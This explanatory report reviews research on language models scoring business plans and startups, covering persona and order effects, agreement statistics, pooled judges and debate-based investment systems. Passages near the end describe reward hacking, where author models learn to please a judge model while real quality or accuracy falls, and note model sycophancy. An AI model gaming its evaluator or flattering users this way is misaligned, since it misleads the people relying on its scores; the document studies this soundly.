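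Csaszar and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to play devil's advocate against a business school's plan to specialize in technology and entrepreneurship after receiving $1 billion. It produced 15 counterarguments, including that a curriculum built around current technology would soon be obsolete. The researchers considered the arguments they discussed reasonable, but the exercise was an illustration, and they did not measure how many of the 15 were sound. They also expected a model to contradict a chief executive without inhibition, which is doubtful because models tend to be sycophantic.

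### Sixty business models, two at a time

Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, ranked business models by comparing them in pairs instead of scoring them. Their first study used 60 business models that an AI had generated for various industries, and their second used 60 that people had submitted to a competition. The researchers paired the business models within each industry, asked which of the two was more likely to succeed, and ranked each business model by the share of comparisons it won.

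The AI judges were language models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. The researchers assigned them roles, including founder, investor and industry expert, and varied the prompt. A base prompt asked for the answer, and a chain-of-thought prompt told the model to reason step by step first. Human experts judged the same pairs.

The researchers also showed each pair to the models in both orders, because a judge that responds to the content will pick the same business whichever comes first. According to *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the paper, GPT-4 Turbo with the chain-of-thought prompt was the most consistent in the first study, giving the same answer in both orders 80.9% of the time. Claude 2 with the base prompt did so 42.2% of the time. In the second study, consistency ranged from 78.1%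 for Llama 3 with the base prompt down to 29.9% for GPT-3.5 with the chain-of-thought prompt.

A judge that tossed a coin would be consistent 50% of the time, so GPT-3.5's 29.9% is much worse than guessing. In the other 70% or so of pairs, it changed its choice when the order of the plans was swapped, which means it picked whichever plan came first both times or whichever came second both times. The chain-of-thought prompt was used for the best result in one study and the worst in the other, so asking for reasoning did not reliably help.

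Pooling the AI judgments across models, roles and prompts helped a great deal. The Pearson correlation between the pooled AI win shares and the experts' win shares was about 0.67 in both studies. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the ranking, was 0.463 for the AI-generated business models, about the same as for people without expertise, and 0.72 for the competition entries.

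A firm usually has to pick one strategy, so the top of the ranking matters most. The pooled AI chose the same top business model as the experts in 5 of 10 industries in the first study and 4 of 10 in the second. Non-experts matched the experts in 2 of 10 in the first study. If every industry contained six business models, blind guessing would match about 1.7 times in 10, so the pooled AI did well above chance but still disagreed with the experts in at least half the industries. Agreeing with the experts also doesn't prove a choice was right, since nobody knows which of the 60 invented businesses would have succeeded.

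Doshi and colleagues separated two reasons why pooling judgments might work. One is diversity, or judgments from different models, roles and prompts, and the other is scale, or more judgments of any kind. Diversity modestly improved agreement with the experts, and scale improved it more. Their diversity figure combines roles with models and prompts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of roles.

### Changing the role and nothing else

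A follow-up, *LLM-as-evaluator in Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026), measured the role's effect separately by keeping one pair of business models fixed and varying the instructions. Business A was an online boutique with a subscription for children's clothes in eco-friendly materials. Business B sold sustainable basics to environmentally conscious millennials. The standard prompt told GPT-4o to answer as an investor in the startup and give a single letter for the business more likely to succeed. The researchers ran every version of the prompt 20 times and recorded the probability that the model assigned to each letter.

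| Change to the prompt | Shift in the probability of choosing A, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Founder instead of investor | 15.8 |
| Environmental activist instead of investor | 69.4 |
| "Has the greater likelihood of success" instead of "is more likely to succeed" | 16.5 |
| "Probable" instead of "likely" | 3.2 (not significant) |
| "Elon Musk backs this model" instead of the same sentence with an unknown name | 13.2 |
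| Which business is "better written" instead of "more likely to succeed" | 12.7 |

As an investor, the model gave A a probability of 68% to 92%, depending on the run. The gaps between the three roles imply that the founder's probability was above 85% and the activist's below 15%, so the activist nearly always chose B, the sustainable clothing business. All three roles were judging which business was more likely to succeed. An activist may well prefer B, but that isn't evidence that customers will buy it, so the role should have changed the model's reasons at most, not its prediction.

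This was a single pair, and B's whole appeal is environmental, which gave the activist something specific to react to. A choice between two payroll services might have come out the same in all three roles. All 20 runs repeat one comparison, so the statistical tests show only that the shift is real for this pair. Still, the result shows a risk in asking a persona for a score. If the hearing-aid maker asks a "hostile competitor" how likely its plan is to succeed, a low number may reflect the character more than the plan. The competitor prompt described earlier avoids this by asking for a countermove, which someone can examine.

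Chance and the choice of model also mattered. In 100 runs of the identical investor prompt, the probability of A varied across a range of 24 percentage points, and the range remained when the researchers turned off random sampling. They then asked six models the question 20 times each. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose A every time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it 15% of the time, and the other four chose it 75% to 85% of the time. Those four included Claude Sonnet 4, so upgrading from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 would usually have reversed the verdict on the same text.

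Newer models and longer reasoning did not clearly remove the instability. GPT-5 gave the better-plan question an average score of 54.6 out of 100 after a brief justification and 65.0 after step-by-step reasoning, and its scores varied more with step-by-step reasoning. All these runs date from August and October 2025, and current models may be steadier. A firm can check this cheaply by running its own review prompt 20 times on one plan.

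How the prompt presents the criteria also affects the scores. The researchers had four OpenAI models score a venture on ten criteria, either one at a time or all in one prompt. Many scores differed by a few points between the two methods, and GPT-4o's score for the structure of the summary differed by 15. Changing the order of the criteria also changed scores. Asking about each criterion separately takes little extra work and keeps the answer on the team from influencing the answer on the financials.

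Camuffo and colleagues recommend using a neutral evaluator by default, letting it answer "cannot judge", and removing names that could sway the model. They also recommend randomizing the order of the options and using at least three wordings of the prompt. For a choice between labels, they recommend running each wording 20 times on two families of models. This advice is about scoring, and a persona can still be useful for raising objections if a neutral prompt or a person does the grading.

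### Two experts, two models and one rubric

The pairwise tests produced one overall verdict, but in *Beyond Black Boxes*, a study whose team also included Camuffo and Gambardella, people and models applied the same written rubric to 1,952 strategy texts. The texts came from 976 managers recruited online. Each wrote at least 250 words on how to build a profitable technology startup that would halve restaurant food waste within five years, then revised the text. One group revised alone, one could consult GPT-4o in an ordinary chat, and one used a system of three GPT-4o assistants the researchers had designed around a particular theory of strategy.

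Two human experts scored every text, before and after revision, without knowing which group it came from. The rubric had five criteria, each scored from 1 to 5: novelty, feasibility and scalability, environmental impact, financial impact and overall quality. OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the same rubric. Each model scored every criterion for every text ten times, and the researchers averaged the 20 results.

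They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two judges would produce by luck:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of cases in which the judges agree. Pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. In the children's clothing test, Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose A and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 75% of the time, so they agreed in 75% of cases. Because Flash always chose A, Pₑ is also 75% and kappa is 0.

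For the strategy texts, the researchers calculated kappa on the exact scores and again after sorting the texts into a top, middle and bottom third.

| Judges compared | Kappa on exact scores | Kappa on thirds |
|---|---|---|
| The two models with each other | 0.070 | 0.008 |
| Human experts with the models | 0.097 | 0.227 |

If the thirds are equal in size, chance produces agreement on 33% of the texts, and a kappa of 0.227 means agreement on about 48%. Experts agreed most with Claude, with a kappa of 0.314 on thirds, or about 54% of the texts. The researchers describe 0.227 as fair agreement. However, Camuffo and colleagues propose in their scoring protocol that a kappa below 0.4 between prompts or models should send the case to people or lead to a redesign. None of these figures would meet that threshold.

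The correlations from the same data look far better. On the first drafts, the models' quality scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the experts'. The results differ because kappa counts only matching labels, while correlation measures whether scores rise and fall together. Suppose the experts give four plans 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient model gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is perfect, but kappa is −0.23 because the judges never give a plan the same score. Sorting into thirds removes this kind of constant leniency, which is probably part of why agreement with the experts rose.

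The near-zero kappa between the two models' quality scores doesn't show that their judgments were unrelated. One model's estimates of the chance of success had a correlation of 0.89 with the other's quality scores, which would be very strange if they disagreed about which texts were good. On the chance of success itself, their kappa was above 0.6. Bunched scores could explain some of the conflict, because if a model gives most texts nearly the same quality score, tiny differences decide which third a text falls into.

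A similar caution applies to the six-model comparison on the clothing businesses, where kappa averaged only 0.026, because those judges saw the same pair over and over. If two judges each choose A 85% of the time, independently from one run to the next, they will agree in about 75% of runs. Chance predicts the same rate, so kappa comes out at zero even though the judges have the same preference. Camuffo and colleagues acknowledge that kappa strictly requires distinct items, but still expect agreement on varied texts to be as bad or worse. That doesn't follow, because varied texts include clearly good and clearly bad ones on which judges can agree.

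The low kappas are a reason for firms to avoid fixed pass marks, such as "revise any plan that scores below 3". The models matched the experts least on exact scores and best on rankings, so a firm can rely on them more for ranking several plans, or several versions of one plan.

AI and human scores seem to agree more easily when the rubric covers things a reader can check. *BizSage* (2026) describes a system of AI agents for business research and compares the scores that GPT-4o and five people with doctoral-level training in economics or business gave to 100 reports. The rank correlation between the model's scores and the average human scores was above 0.75 on every criterion, and agreement was strongest on relevance and grounding, meaning whether the claims rest on evidence. *BizSage* concludes that the model's scores are well calibrated. A rank correlation can't establish that, because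 it would be the same if the model added a point to every score.

Experts disagree about business ideas, so their average judgment may be the wrong target for an AI judge. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a model judge that imitates the experts as a group with judges that each imitate one person. For a strategy review, the second approach is closer to what people want from a persona, because a board's chair and its finance chief object to different things and an average of the two may resemble neither.

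### How experts and models scored the AI-assisted revisions

*Beyond Black Boxes* also lets us check whether model judges favor text that a model helped write. The table shows how much more each AI group improved from draft to revision than the managers who revised alone.

| Improvement compared with revising alone | Human experts | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1 to 5), ordinary chat | +0.26 | +0.10 |
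| Quality (1 to 5), three-assistant system | −0.03 (not significant) | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Chance of success, ordinary chat | +6.2 points | +0.3 points (not significant) |
| Chance of success, three-assistant system | −0.9 points (not significant) | +0.5 points |

Quality scores from both the experts and the models were higher with the ordinary chat but not, on average, with the three-assistant system. The gain from the chat was less than half as large in the models' scores as in the experts', so a firm that relied on the models' scores would have seen the right direction but underestimated the benefit. For 184 managers with at least ten years of managerial experience, the three-assistant system did raise quality, by 0.42 according to the experts and 0.11 according to the models.

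The expert and model judges disagreed on the chance of success. The experts' ratings showed a gain of 6 percentage points for the ordinary chat and none for the three-assistant system, while the models' ratings showed a statistically significant gain only for the three-assistant system. That gain was half a percentage point, too small to influence any decision, so the reversal should not be given much weight.

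The scores show little sign of favoritism, even though o4-mini comes from the same company as the model that helped with the revisions. Model judges gave the AI-assisted texts less credit than the experts did. However, their scores seem to vary less in general, which could hide a modest preference. The texts were also not the model's work alone, because the managers decided what to keep.

The managers' own opinions were the least reliable measure of whether their plans had improved. Those who used the three-assistant system raised their estimated chance of success by 3.3 points more than those who revised alone, and reported more confidence, but the experts saw no improvement on average.

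### What averaging removes

Doshi and colleagues found that pooling many poor judgments produced a fairly good one. A short derivation shows why pooling helps and where the benefit stops. Suppose k reviewers score a plan, and each score equals the plan's true quality plus an error. Each error has variance s², a measure of its spread, and any two reviewers' errors have correlation r. When r is 0, the errors are unrelated, and when r is 1, all the reviewers make the same error.

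The variance of a sum of errors is the sum of the individual variances plus a term for every ordered pair. There are k reviewers, each contributing s², and k(k − 1) ordered pairs, each contributing rs². The average divides the sum by k, which divides its variance by k²:

variance of the average = [ks² + k(k − 1)rs²] ÷ k² = s²(r + (1 − r) ÷ k)

Adding reviewers shrinks the second part, (1 − r) ÷ k, but not the first part, r. With ten reviewers, the variance is s²(0.1 + 0.09) = 0.19s² when r = 0.1 and s²(0.6 + 0.04) = 0.64s² when r = 0.6.

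| Reviewers | Variance if r = 0 | Variance if r = 0.1 | Variance if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00s² | 1.00s² | 1.00s² |
| 3 | 0.33s² | 0.40s² | 0.73s² |
| 10 | 0.10s² | 0.19s² | 0.64s² |
| 100 | 0.01s² | 0.11s² | 0.60s² |

The typical error is the square root of the variance. If one reviewer of the hearing-aid plan is typically off by 10 points out of 100, the average of ten reviewers is typically off by about 4.4 points when their errors are correlated at r = 0.1, and by 8 points when r = 0.6. The ten reviewers are then about as accurate as five independent ones at r = 0.1, and about as accurate as one and a half at r = 0.6. At r = 0.6, going from ten reviewers to a hundred reduces the typical error only from 8 points to about 7.8.

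The formula helps to explain why the number of judgments mattered more than their diversity in Doshi and colleagues' results. More judgments reduce the second part, and greater diversity reduces r. Much of the error in single answers was random variation between runs, which repetition could remove. Once that is gone, further runs of the same model and prompt add almost nothing, because they share the model's misreadings of the plan. Models from different companies should have a lower r than copies of one model, though they also make many of the same mistakes.

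Running the comparison once in each order cancels a model's steady preference for whichever plan comes first. The error favors A when A comes first and favors B by the same amount when B comes first, so r is −1 for this part of the error. With k = 2 the formula gives s²(−1 + 2 ÷ 2) = 0. Twenty runs in the same order would not reduce this error at all.

Averaging reduces only the scatter around the panel's average error, so it doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) compares five model judges with 26 payment-industry experts on assessments of merchant risk. The models gave scores 0.46 points higher than the experts did on average, and nearly every combination of judge, model under review and criterion showed the same leniency. If the gap is about the same for every plan, a firm can correct it by having people score a sample of old plans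 and subtracting the difference from the models' scores.

In the same comparison, the models that seemed harsh on their own work by the other models' standard came closest to the human experts, but a majority vote would have overruled them. When agreement is low, Camuffo and colleagues suggest replacing a simple vote with methods such as Dawid–Skene, which weights each judge by its estimated reliability. Without known answers, the method estimates reliability from how well a judge agrees with the rest, so it too can give more weight to judges that share an error.

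The best single judge can beat a pooled judgment. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared predicted rankings of ventures with the actual rankings. The correlation with the actual ranking was 0.19 for a crowd of online participants and 0.74 for the best single model.

The formula also assumes that every reviewer is estimating the same thing, but the investor, the founder and the activist in the clothing test behaved as if they were answering different questions. Their average therefore depends on who is on the panel. Adding a second activist would lower the average probability of A by about 13 points, even though no one had learned anything new about either business. For the same reason, the hearing-aid maker's director, competitor and regulator should report separately, and repeated runs should be averaged only within one role.

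Even within one role, an average can hide the most valuable review. Suppose nine runs of the director prompt score the hearing-aid plan 75 out of 100, and the tenth scores it 30 after finding that the revenue is €3.6 million instead of €4.2 million. The average is 70.5, which suggests a sound plan with minor weaknesses. The tenth score is a statistical outlier, but it is the only correct one. A firm that uses scores to check a plan should read the objections behind the lowest score and test them against the plan's text before calculating the average.

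## A critic told to argue against the investment: 259 startups

A model that agrees with expert judges about a business idea can still be wrong, because the experts may be wrong too. *DIALECTIC* (Bae, Malberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares an AI system's verdicts with what later happened to real startups. The system imitates the investment committee of a venture capital firm, which buys stakes in young companies knowing that most will fail. It writes arguments for and against each investment, has a critic attack every argument, and bases its decision on the scores of the arguments that survive. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini plays all the parts.

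### From collected facts to a decision score

The system first collects facts about a startup, starting from four fixed questions about its founders, product, market and fit with the investor's strategy. The model splits each question into narrower ones suited to the startup's industry. It answers the narrowest first, from a company summary and, if necessary, a web search, and uses those answers to answer the broader questions. For an invented startup that sells sensors to warn supermarkets when a freezer fails, the facts might include that twelve shops pay for the product and that all twelve belong to one chain.

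The set of facts doesn't change after this. The later steps can only choose from it, interpret it and rephrase it.

The model then writes arguments for and against investing. One argument in favor might be that twelve shops already pay for the sensors and none has cancelled, so the product solves a real problem. The instructions for the arguments against include the rule that "Lack of data is not a good contra argument." This makes some sense for young companies, since public information about them is always thin and nearly all would attract the same objection. But it rules out the most useful objection to the hearing-aid plan, that nobody had given a source for the claim about factory capacity.

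The critic then plays an experienced investor who opposes the deal and must persuade a colleague who favors it not to invest. It has three or four sentences and must work from the collected facts. In the example, the critic might reply that one chain accounts for all the sales, so a single cancellation would leave the startup with no customers. When the argument under review is against investing, the critic instead wants the deal and argues for it.

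An evaluator then reads the argument and the critique and scores the argument from 1 to 7 on each of 14 criteria, for a total between 14 and 98. Bae and colleagues adapted the criteria from a published classification of argument quality, and the criteria fall roughly into four groups.

| Concern | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Whether the premises are believable and support the conclusion | Local acceptability, local relevance, local sufficiency, cogency |
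| Effect on the investors | Credibility, emotional appeal, effectiveness |
| Presentation | Clarity, appropriateness, arrangement |
| Value to the overall decision | Global acceptability, global relevance, global sufficiency, reasonableness |

None of the criteria measures how likely the startup is to succeed. Credibility means the argument makes its author appear trustworthy, and effectiveness means it persuades. The first criterion covers whether the premises are plausible given the collected facts, but the published prompt gives the evaluator only the argument and the critique. The evaluator will therefore probably notice a misstated fact only if the critic has pointed it out.

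For each criterion, the evaluator also writes a sentence on how to raise the score. A refiner receives this feedback along with the facts and the old argument, but not the critique. Its prompt describes it as sure that the company is a good investment and instructs it to revise the argument "to reach better argument quality scores". If the feedback mentions the startup's dependence on one customer, the refiner might write: "Twelve shops already pay, none has cancelled, and because they belong to one chain, a single agreement could bring in all the others." This presents the risk as a selling point, although the startup still depends on one customer.

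The refiner has no instruction that would let it concede the point. A bad argument can only drop out by scoring lower than the others on its side, since the system keeps the best five on each side after a round and, in the settings that worked best, four after the last. The decision score is then

decision score = S₊ − S₋ + τ

where S₊ is the total score of the surviving arguments for investing, S₋ is the total for those against, and τ is a number that the investor sets. The system recommends investing if the result is above zero. Suppose the arguments for the sensor firm total 300 and those against total 290. With τ at 0, the score is 10 and the system recommends the deal. An investor who wants a lead of more than 20 points sets τ to −20, which makes the score −10, and the system rejects it.

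### The startups and their outcomes

Five venture capital funds supplied their watchlists, which contained 3,441 entries from 2021. A startup counted as successful if by September 1, 2025 it had raised a series A round (usually the first large investment after the initial "seed" money) or a later round.

Hindsight can easily distort tests on past decisions. A web search today for a startup that raised €20 million in 2023 will return news of that funding. Bae and colleagues therefore set the cutoff at the announcement of each startup's first funding round. They used a copy of the startup's website archived before that date, limited searches to earlier results, and took company data from a January 2022 copy of Crunchbase, a commercial database of startups. They also removed startups that the funds had noticed only after the first round was public, because the funds could no longer have joined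 that round. That step alone reduced the list from 1,715 to 587.

The requirements removed more than 90% of the original entries, leaving 259 startups with a traceable public record, of which 25% were successful. The researchers split them at random into a validation set of 129 and a test set of 130, with the same share of successes in each. They used the validation set to choose how many rounds of critique to run and how many arguments to keep, then measured the chosen version on the test set. The test set gives a fairer estimate because settings chosen to suit one group of startups tend to look better on that group than on a new one.

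### The precision-recall curve

For startups, precision is the share of picks that succeed, and recall is the share of successes that are picked. Both depend on τ, since a strict investor picks only a few startups from the top of the ranking and a lenient one picks many. Suppose a system ranks eight startups, two of which will succeed, and puts those two in first and fourth place.

| Startups picked | Successes among them | Precision | Recall |
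|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Top 2 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Top 4 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| All 8 | 2 | 25% | 100% |

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every cutoff, and the area under it summarizes the whole ranking in one number. Here precision is 100% for the first half of the successes and 50% for the second half, so the area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A perfect ranking would score 1.

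If a quarter of all the startups succeed, a random ranking scores about 0.25 rather than 0. About a quarter of any random selection will succeed, however many startups the investor picks, so the precision-recall curve is roughly flat at 0.25 and the area under it is about 0.25. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* explains that the baseline is always the share of positive cases. An area of 0.25 would therefore be no better than chance here, but impressive if only 2% of startups succeeded.

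### Two rounds and the result on new startups

On the validation set, the area rose with each of the first two rounds of critique and refinement, then fell from the third round onwards. The argument scores kept rising with every added round, and the arguments grew longer and cited more facts. Bae and colleagues chose two rounds, with four surviving arguments on each side. They attribute the later decline to "over-refinement", such as redundancy or drift from the point.

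On the test set, this version scored 0.2422. Of the 130 startups, 32 or 33 succeeded, so a random ordering would score about 0.25 on average. The full procedure of fact trees, opposing critics and 14 criteria therefore ranked new startups no better than chance. The slightly lower score is not evidence that the system is worse than chance, because the scores of random orderings of so few startups vary by a few hundredths.

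There is some doubt about the peak at two rounds for the same reason. It comes from 129 startups, about 32 of which succeeded, and the advantage vanished on the test set, so it may have been luck on the validation set. The steady rise in argument scores is much less likely to be an accident, because the system was built to produce it.

In their March 2026 abstract, Bae and colleagues make a different comparison and state that the system matches the precision of human investors. The five funds had invested in 6 of the 259 startups, and 2 of those succeeded, which is a precision of 33%. With so few cases, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 78%. Six startups picked at random from the 259 would include at least two successes 47% of the time. Only three of the investments are in the test set, so the funds' precision there must be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

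The funds may also have had better judgment than the six investments suggest. The researchers removed entries marked "Missed Deals", which may include startups that a fund wanted but couldn't get. But a fund can help the companies it backs raise more money, which would inflate its measured precision. Six investments are too few to separate these effects.

Bae and colleagues also compared DIALECTIC with a single plain prompt, which gave GPT-5-mini the same collected facts and asked it to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it would invest. At a similar level of recall, the prompt's precision was about the same as the full system's. The researchers suggest that the prompt may look better than it is because GPT-5-mini could have learned in training what became of these companies. That is a reasonable worry, but it also applies to DIALECTIC, which uses the same model to write and score its arguments.

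The paper presents the ranking as the system's advantage, because a fund with time to examine 20 startups can take the top 20, whereas a yes-or-no prompt may return 5 or 50. This is useful only if the ranking is informative. The paper states that successful companies cluster near the top, but this is hard to reconcile with an area under the curve of 0.2422 on the test set.

The paper lists several other limits. Venture capital has little signal and much noise, and performance was sensitive to the settings and the sample of startups. Some Crunchbase entries may contain information from shortly after the decision. Raising another round is a crude definition of success, and the startups are all young European companies. Two venture capital firms, Earlybird and UVC Partners, funded the work, and three of the five authors are affiliated with one of them. The paper omits the most important comparison,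 between its area and the 0.25 of a random ranking.

The debate in DIALECTIC did not help to pick successful startups, but language models may still be able to do so, at least from founders' backgrounds. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on predicting which founders would succeed. It put the market's precision at 1.9% and that of the best venture capital firms at 2.9 times as much. On the benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 achieved more than six times the baseline precision. The funds in DIALECTIC achieved 1.3 times the success rate of all 259 startups.

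### Convincing arguments and correct forecasts

Later rounds can raise the scores without improving the forecast because they add no information. The system collects all its facts before the critic starts, and the critic can't gather more. *ASTRA* (2026) describes the same limit in a system that diagnoses technical support tickets, where a judge model sent drafts back for up to five rounds. Among the 674 tickets that used every round, the answers became slightly more complete, but accuracy hardly changed. The drafts also lost technical depth because the model replaced error codes and parameter values with general explanation.

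DIALECTIC also refines the arguments on both sides, which can erase a real difference between them. Suppose that the four arguments for a promising startup score 70 each at first and the four against score 55, so the decision score is 60 (with τ at 0). After several rounds, the refiner has raised them to 90 and 88, and the decision score is 8. An evaluator whose scores vary by a few points from run to run could easily reverse the decision. The first drafts showed that it was harder to argue against this startup, and skilled rewriting of the weaker side hides that. The paper doesn't report whether the gap shrank in this way, so this is only one possible explanation for the decline after round two.

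A third possibility is that the author learns to write what the judge scores highly. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays over five rounds, following scores and comments from a second copy of GPT-3.5. The judge's scores rose well above those of human raters, who found that quality fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept improving only for grammar and punctuation. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and current models may do better still.

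Hiding each essay's earlier drafts and comments from a GPT-3.5 judge made a large difference, bringing its scores close to the human ones. DIALECTIC's evaluator prompt contains no earlier drafts, so this problem is probably milder there. The result is another reason to score each revision of a strategy memo in a fresh session.

A separate judge can detect when further revision makes the work worse. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025), a model revised its advice to Japanese rice growers ten times. Crop scientists' average rating rose from 3.68 for the original to 4.91 after three rounds, then fell to 2.64 after ten. Language models' ratings of the same advice also rose and then fell.

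The problem gets worse when the judge's approval is used to train the author model. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained on reasoning problems with rewards from an AI evaluator. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed while the reward kept increasing, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator accepted. Giving the evaluator the true answer for just 1% of the problems prevented the collapse. A firm reviewing plans doesn't usually train models, but it can do something similar by including a few claims it already knows to be true or false and checking whether the reviewer's verdicts on them change as the text gets smoother.

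Share trading allows a more direct comparison between the quality of an argument and the quality of a decision, because prices show within months how the decision turned out. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*, Huang, Alrassan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents with roles such as value investor and risk manager propose portfolios, criticize one another and revise. A separate model scored their reasoning for logic, evidence, attention to alternatives and sound causal claims. Across 210 simulated runs on historical data, the correlation between the reasoning score and the portfolio's return was 0.03.

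That figure is weak evidence, because nearly all the reasoning scores were close to 0.84, leaving little variation to correlate with anything. The effect of the prompts is better evidence. Detailed instructions to list claims, evidence and assumptions raised the average reasoning score from 0.72 to 0.84, but over 35 market scenarios, three agents with these instructions earned an average of 4.08% a quarter, against 4.16% for three with basic prompts. The agents with better-argued portfolios took less risk, partly because they kept 17% of their money in cash, compared with 8% for the others.

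Huang and colleagues point out that low-risk choices such as holding cash are hard to argue against, even when they are poor investments. In their longest debate, with four agents and five rounds, the cash share rose from between 10% and 50% in the first proposals to between 55% and 61% at the end. They tested that setup in only two scenarios, so its losses are weak evidence, but a similar drift towards caution is a plausible risk for any strategy review. A critic can always find something that might go wrong with entering a new market, but it is harder to quote a passage from the plan that shows what the company would lose by staying out. A director persona that rewards an author model for answering every objection may therefore end up with a plan that is hard to criticise but earns nothing.

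Studies that measure only the quality of the debate can't detect any of this. In *Towards Cognitive Synergy in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Kostka and Chudziak (2025) gave AI agents a case much closer to corporate strategy, a technology company dividing $12 million between edge computing, quantum computing and blockchain. Adding a critic raised the rating for argument quality from 2.75 to 3.00 out of 5, and the final recommendation dealt with 26% of the risks raised, up from none. The gains were larger when the agents also had to anticipate one another's views. But an AI judge gave all the ratings, and the single case was invented, so there was no real outcome to check them against. In Bae and colleagues' study, argument scores also rose but didn't help predict which startups would succeed.

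DIALECTIC counts a startup as successful if it raises a series A round, which requires convincing other investors. A measure of how well a case convinces investors was therefore more likely to predict this outcome than to predict profits, but it still didn't beat chance on the test set.

The same loop appears in strategy work whenever an author model revises a memo until a reviewer model's score passes some mark. In the hearing-aid plan, a low score for operations would lead the author model to write a more confident and detailed paragraph about factory capacity, but the factory could still make only 1,500 extra devices. A simple safeguard is to ask what each revision changed. A new figure, a source or a different decision may improve the plan, while a better answer to the reviewer usually improves only the memo.

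### A skeptic that can only lower the score

A critic can also change the score directly, without an author revising the argument in response. *DealsFlow* (Tang, Carson and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Sapphire Capital Partners, a British fund manager. A model (GPT-6 Luna) reads a startup's pitch and outside evidence and scores six categories, including the founders, the market and the customers won so far. A second call to the same model acts as a skeptic, told to lower a score only if it can name a specific contradiction or implausibility. Ordinary code then ignores any increase and limits each cut to 20 points out of 100. Another rule caps the scores for factual categories that no outside source supports.

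The researchers tested this on 142 investments at least three years old, 43 of which the fund had written off completely. The rank correlation between the score and the investment's value relative to its cost was 0.38 for a single call without the skeptic or the cap, 0.44 with the skeptic and 0.45 with both. The skeptic lowered the average score of the failures by 4.2 points, from 67.5 to 63.3, but lowered that of investments that had more than doubled by only 1.2 points, from 79.8 to 78.6.

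The improvement was statistically significant but small, and hindsight may have produced some or all of it. Unlike Bae and colleagues, Tang and colleagues did not limit searches to the period before the decision. The system also checked the current company register, so the skeptic could lower a company's score just because the register listed it as dissolved. Outside sources supported 64% of the factual categories for investments that more than doubled, compared with 38% for those written off. Early progress could explain this difference, but so could years of later press coverage. GPT-6 Luna's training data also runs to May 2026, after most of the outcomes.

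Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test a neutral second reviewer that could raise scores as well as lower them, or an average of two ordinary scores. The gain may therefore come from having a second review of any kind rather than from the skeptical role. Averaging two noisy scores would be expected to help a little anyway.

They also tried the system on 20 new applications, for which hindsight was impossible but outcomes are still unknown. Two analysts averaged 18.9 minutes per application with the system's report, including time spent checking and correcting it, and 44.7 minutes without it. The analysts found that the cited sources fully supported 84% of 240 claims. But 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction, and the reports had missed nine material issues. Both analysts work with the fund manager and could see the system's scores as they checked, so an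 outside reviewer might have found more problems.

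## Strategic preferences and errors that author and reviewer share

In the DealsFlow system, one model scored each startup and also played the skeptic who could lower the score. If that model has learned something false about a market, the scorer and the skeptic will probably both repeat it, leaving the error unchallenged. A fresh session doesn't help, because the mistake comes from training. A shared preference is even harder to notice than a shared factual error. An author model that favors premium products will tend to propose one, and a reviewer with the same preference may not object, however hostile its persona.

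### Seven choices, mostly one answer

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, a Harvard Business Review article, asked ChatGPT, GPT-5 (through OpenAI's programming interface), Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral to pick one of two options in seven strategic dilemmas:

- differentiation (a distinctive product at a higher price) or commoditization (a standard product at the lowest cost)
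- augmentation (technology that helps employees) or automation (technology that replaces them)
- long-term or short-term performance
- collaboration or competition with other firms
- decentralized or centralized authority
- radical or incremental innovation
- exploration (new markets and technologies) or exploitation (better returns from the existing business)

Each model's result was its average over 50 runs. On most of the dilemmas, nearly every model leaned the same way, overwhelmingly choosing differentiation, augmentation and the long term. Only exploration versus exploitation clearly divided them. Romasanta and colleagues attribute this to the training text, in which words like "differentiation" have pleasant associations and words like "centralization" don't. That is plausible, but the experiments didn't test what caused the preferences.

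The researchers then tried to shift the answers by varying the prompt in more than 15,000 trials, using only ChatGPT. They reversed the order of the options, asked for pros and cons, promised a reward for success or assigned a role ("you are the manager"). None of these changes moved the answers on differentiation or augmentation by as much as 2%. On the other five choices, the answers moved by 22% on average, sometimes towards the favored option and sometimes away from it. Most of this shift came from reversing the options, which made the favored answer 19% less likely. Doshi and colleagues also found this order effect.

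At least 15,000 more trials varied the type of company, from a technology startup to a construction firm, and the amount of detail given about it. Context shifted the answers by only 11% on average, again in both directions. In the Fortune news report *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, Rogelberg (2026) describes these trials as covering all seven models, which makes the evidence look broader than it is.

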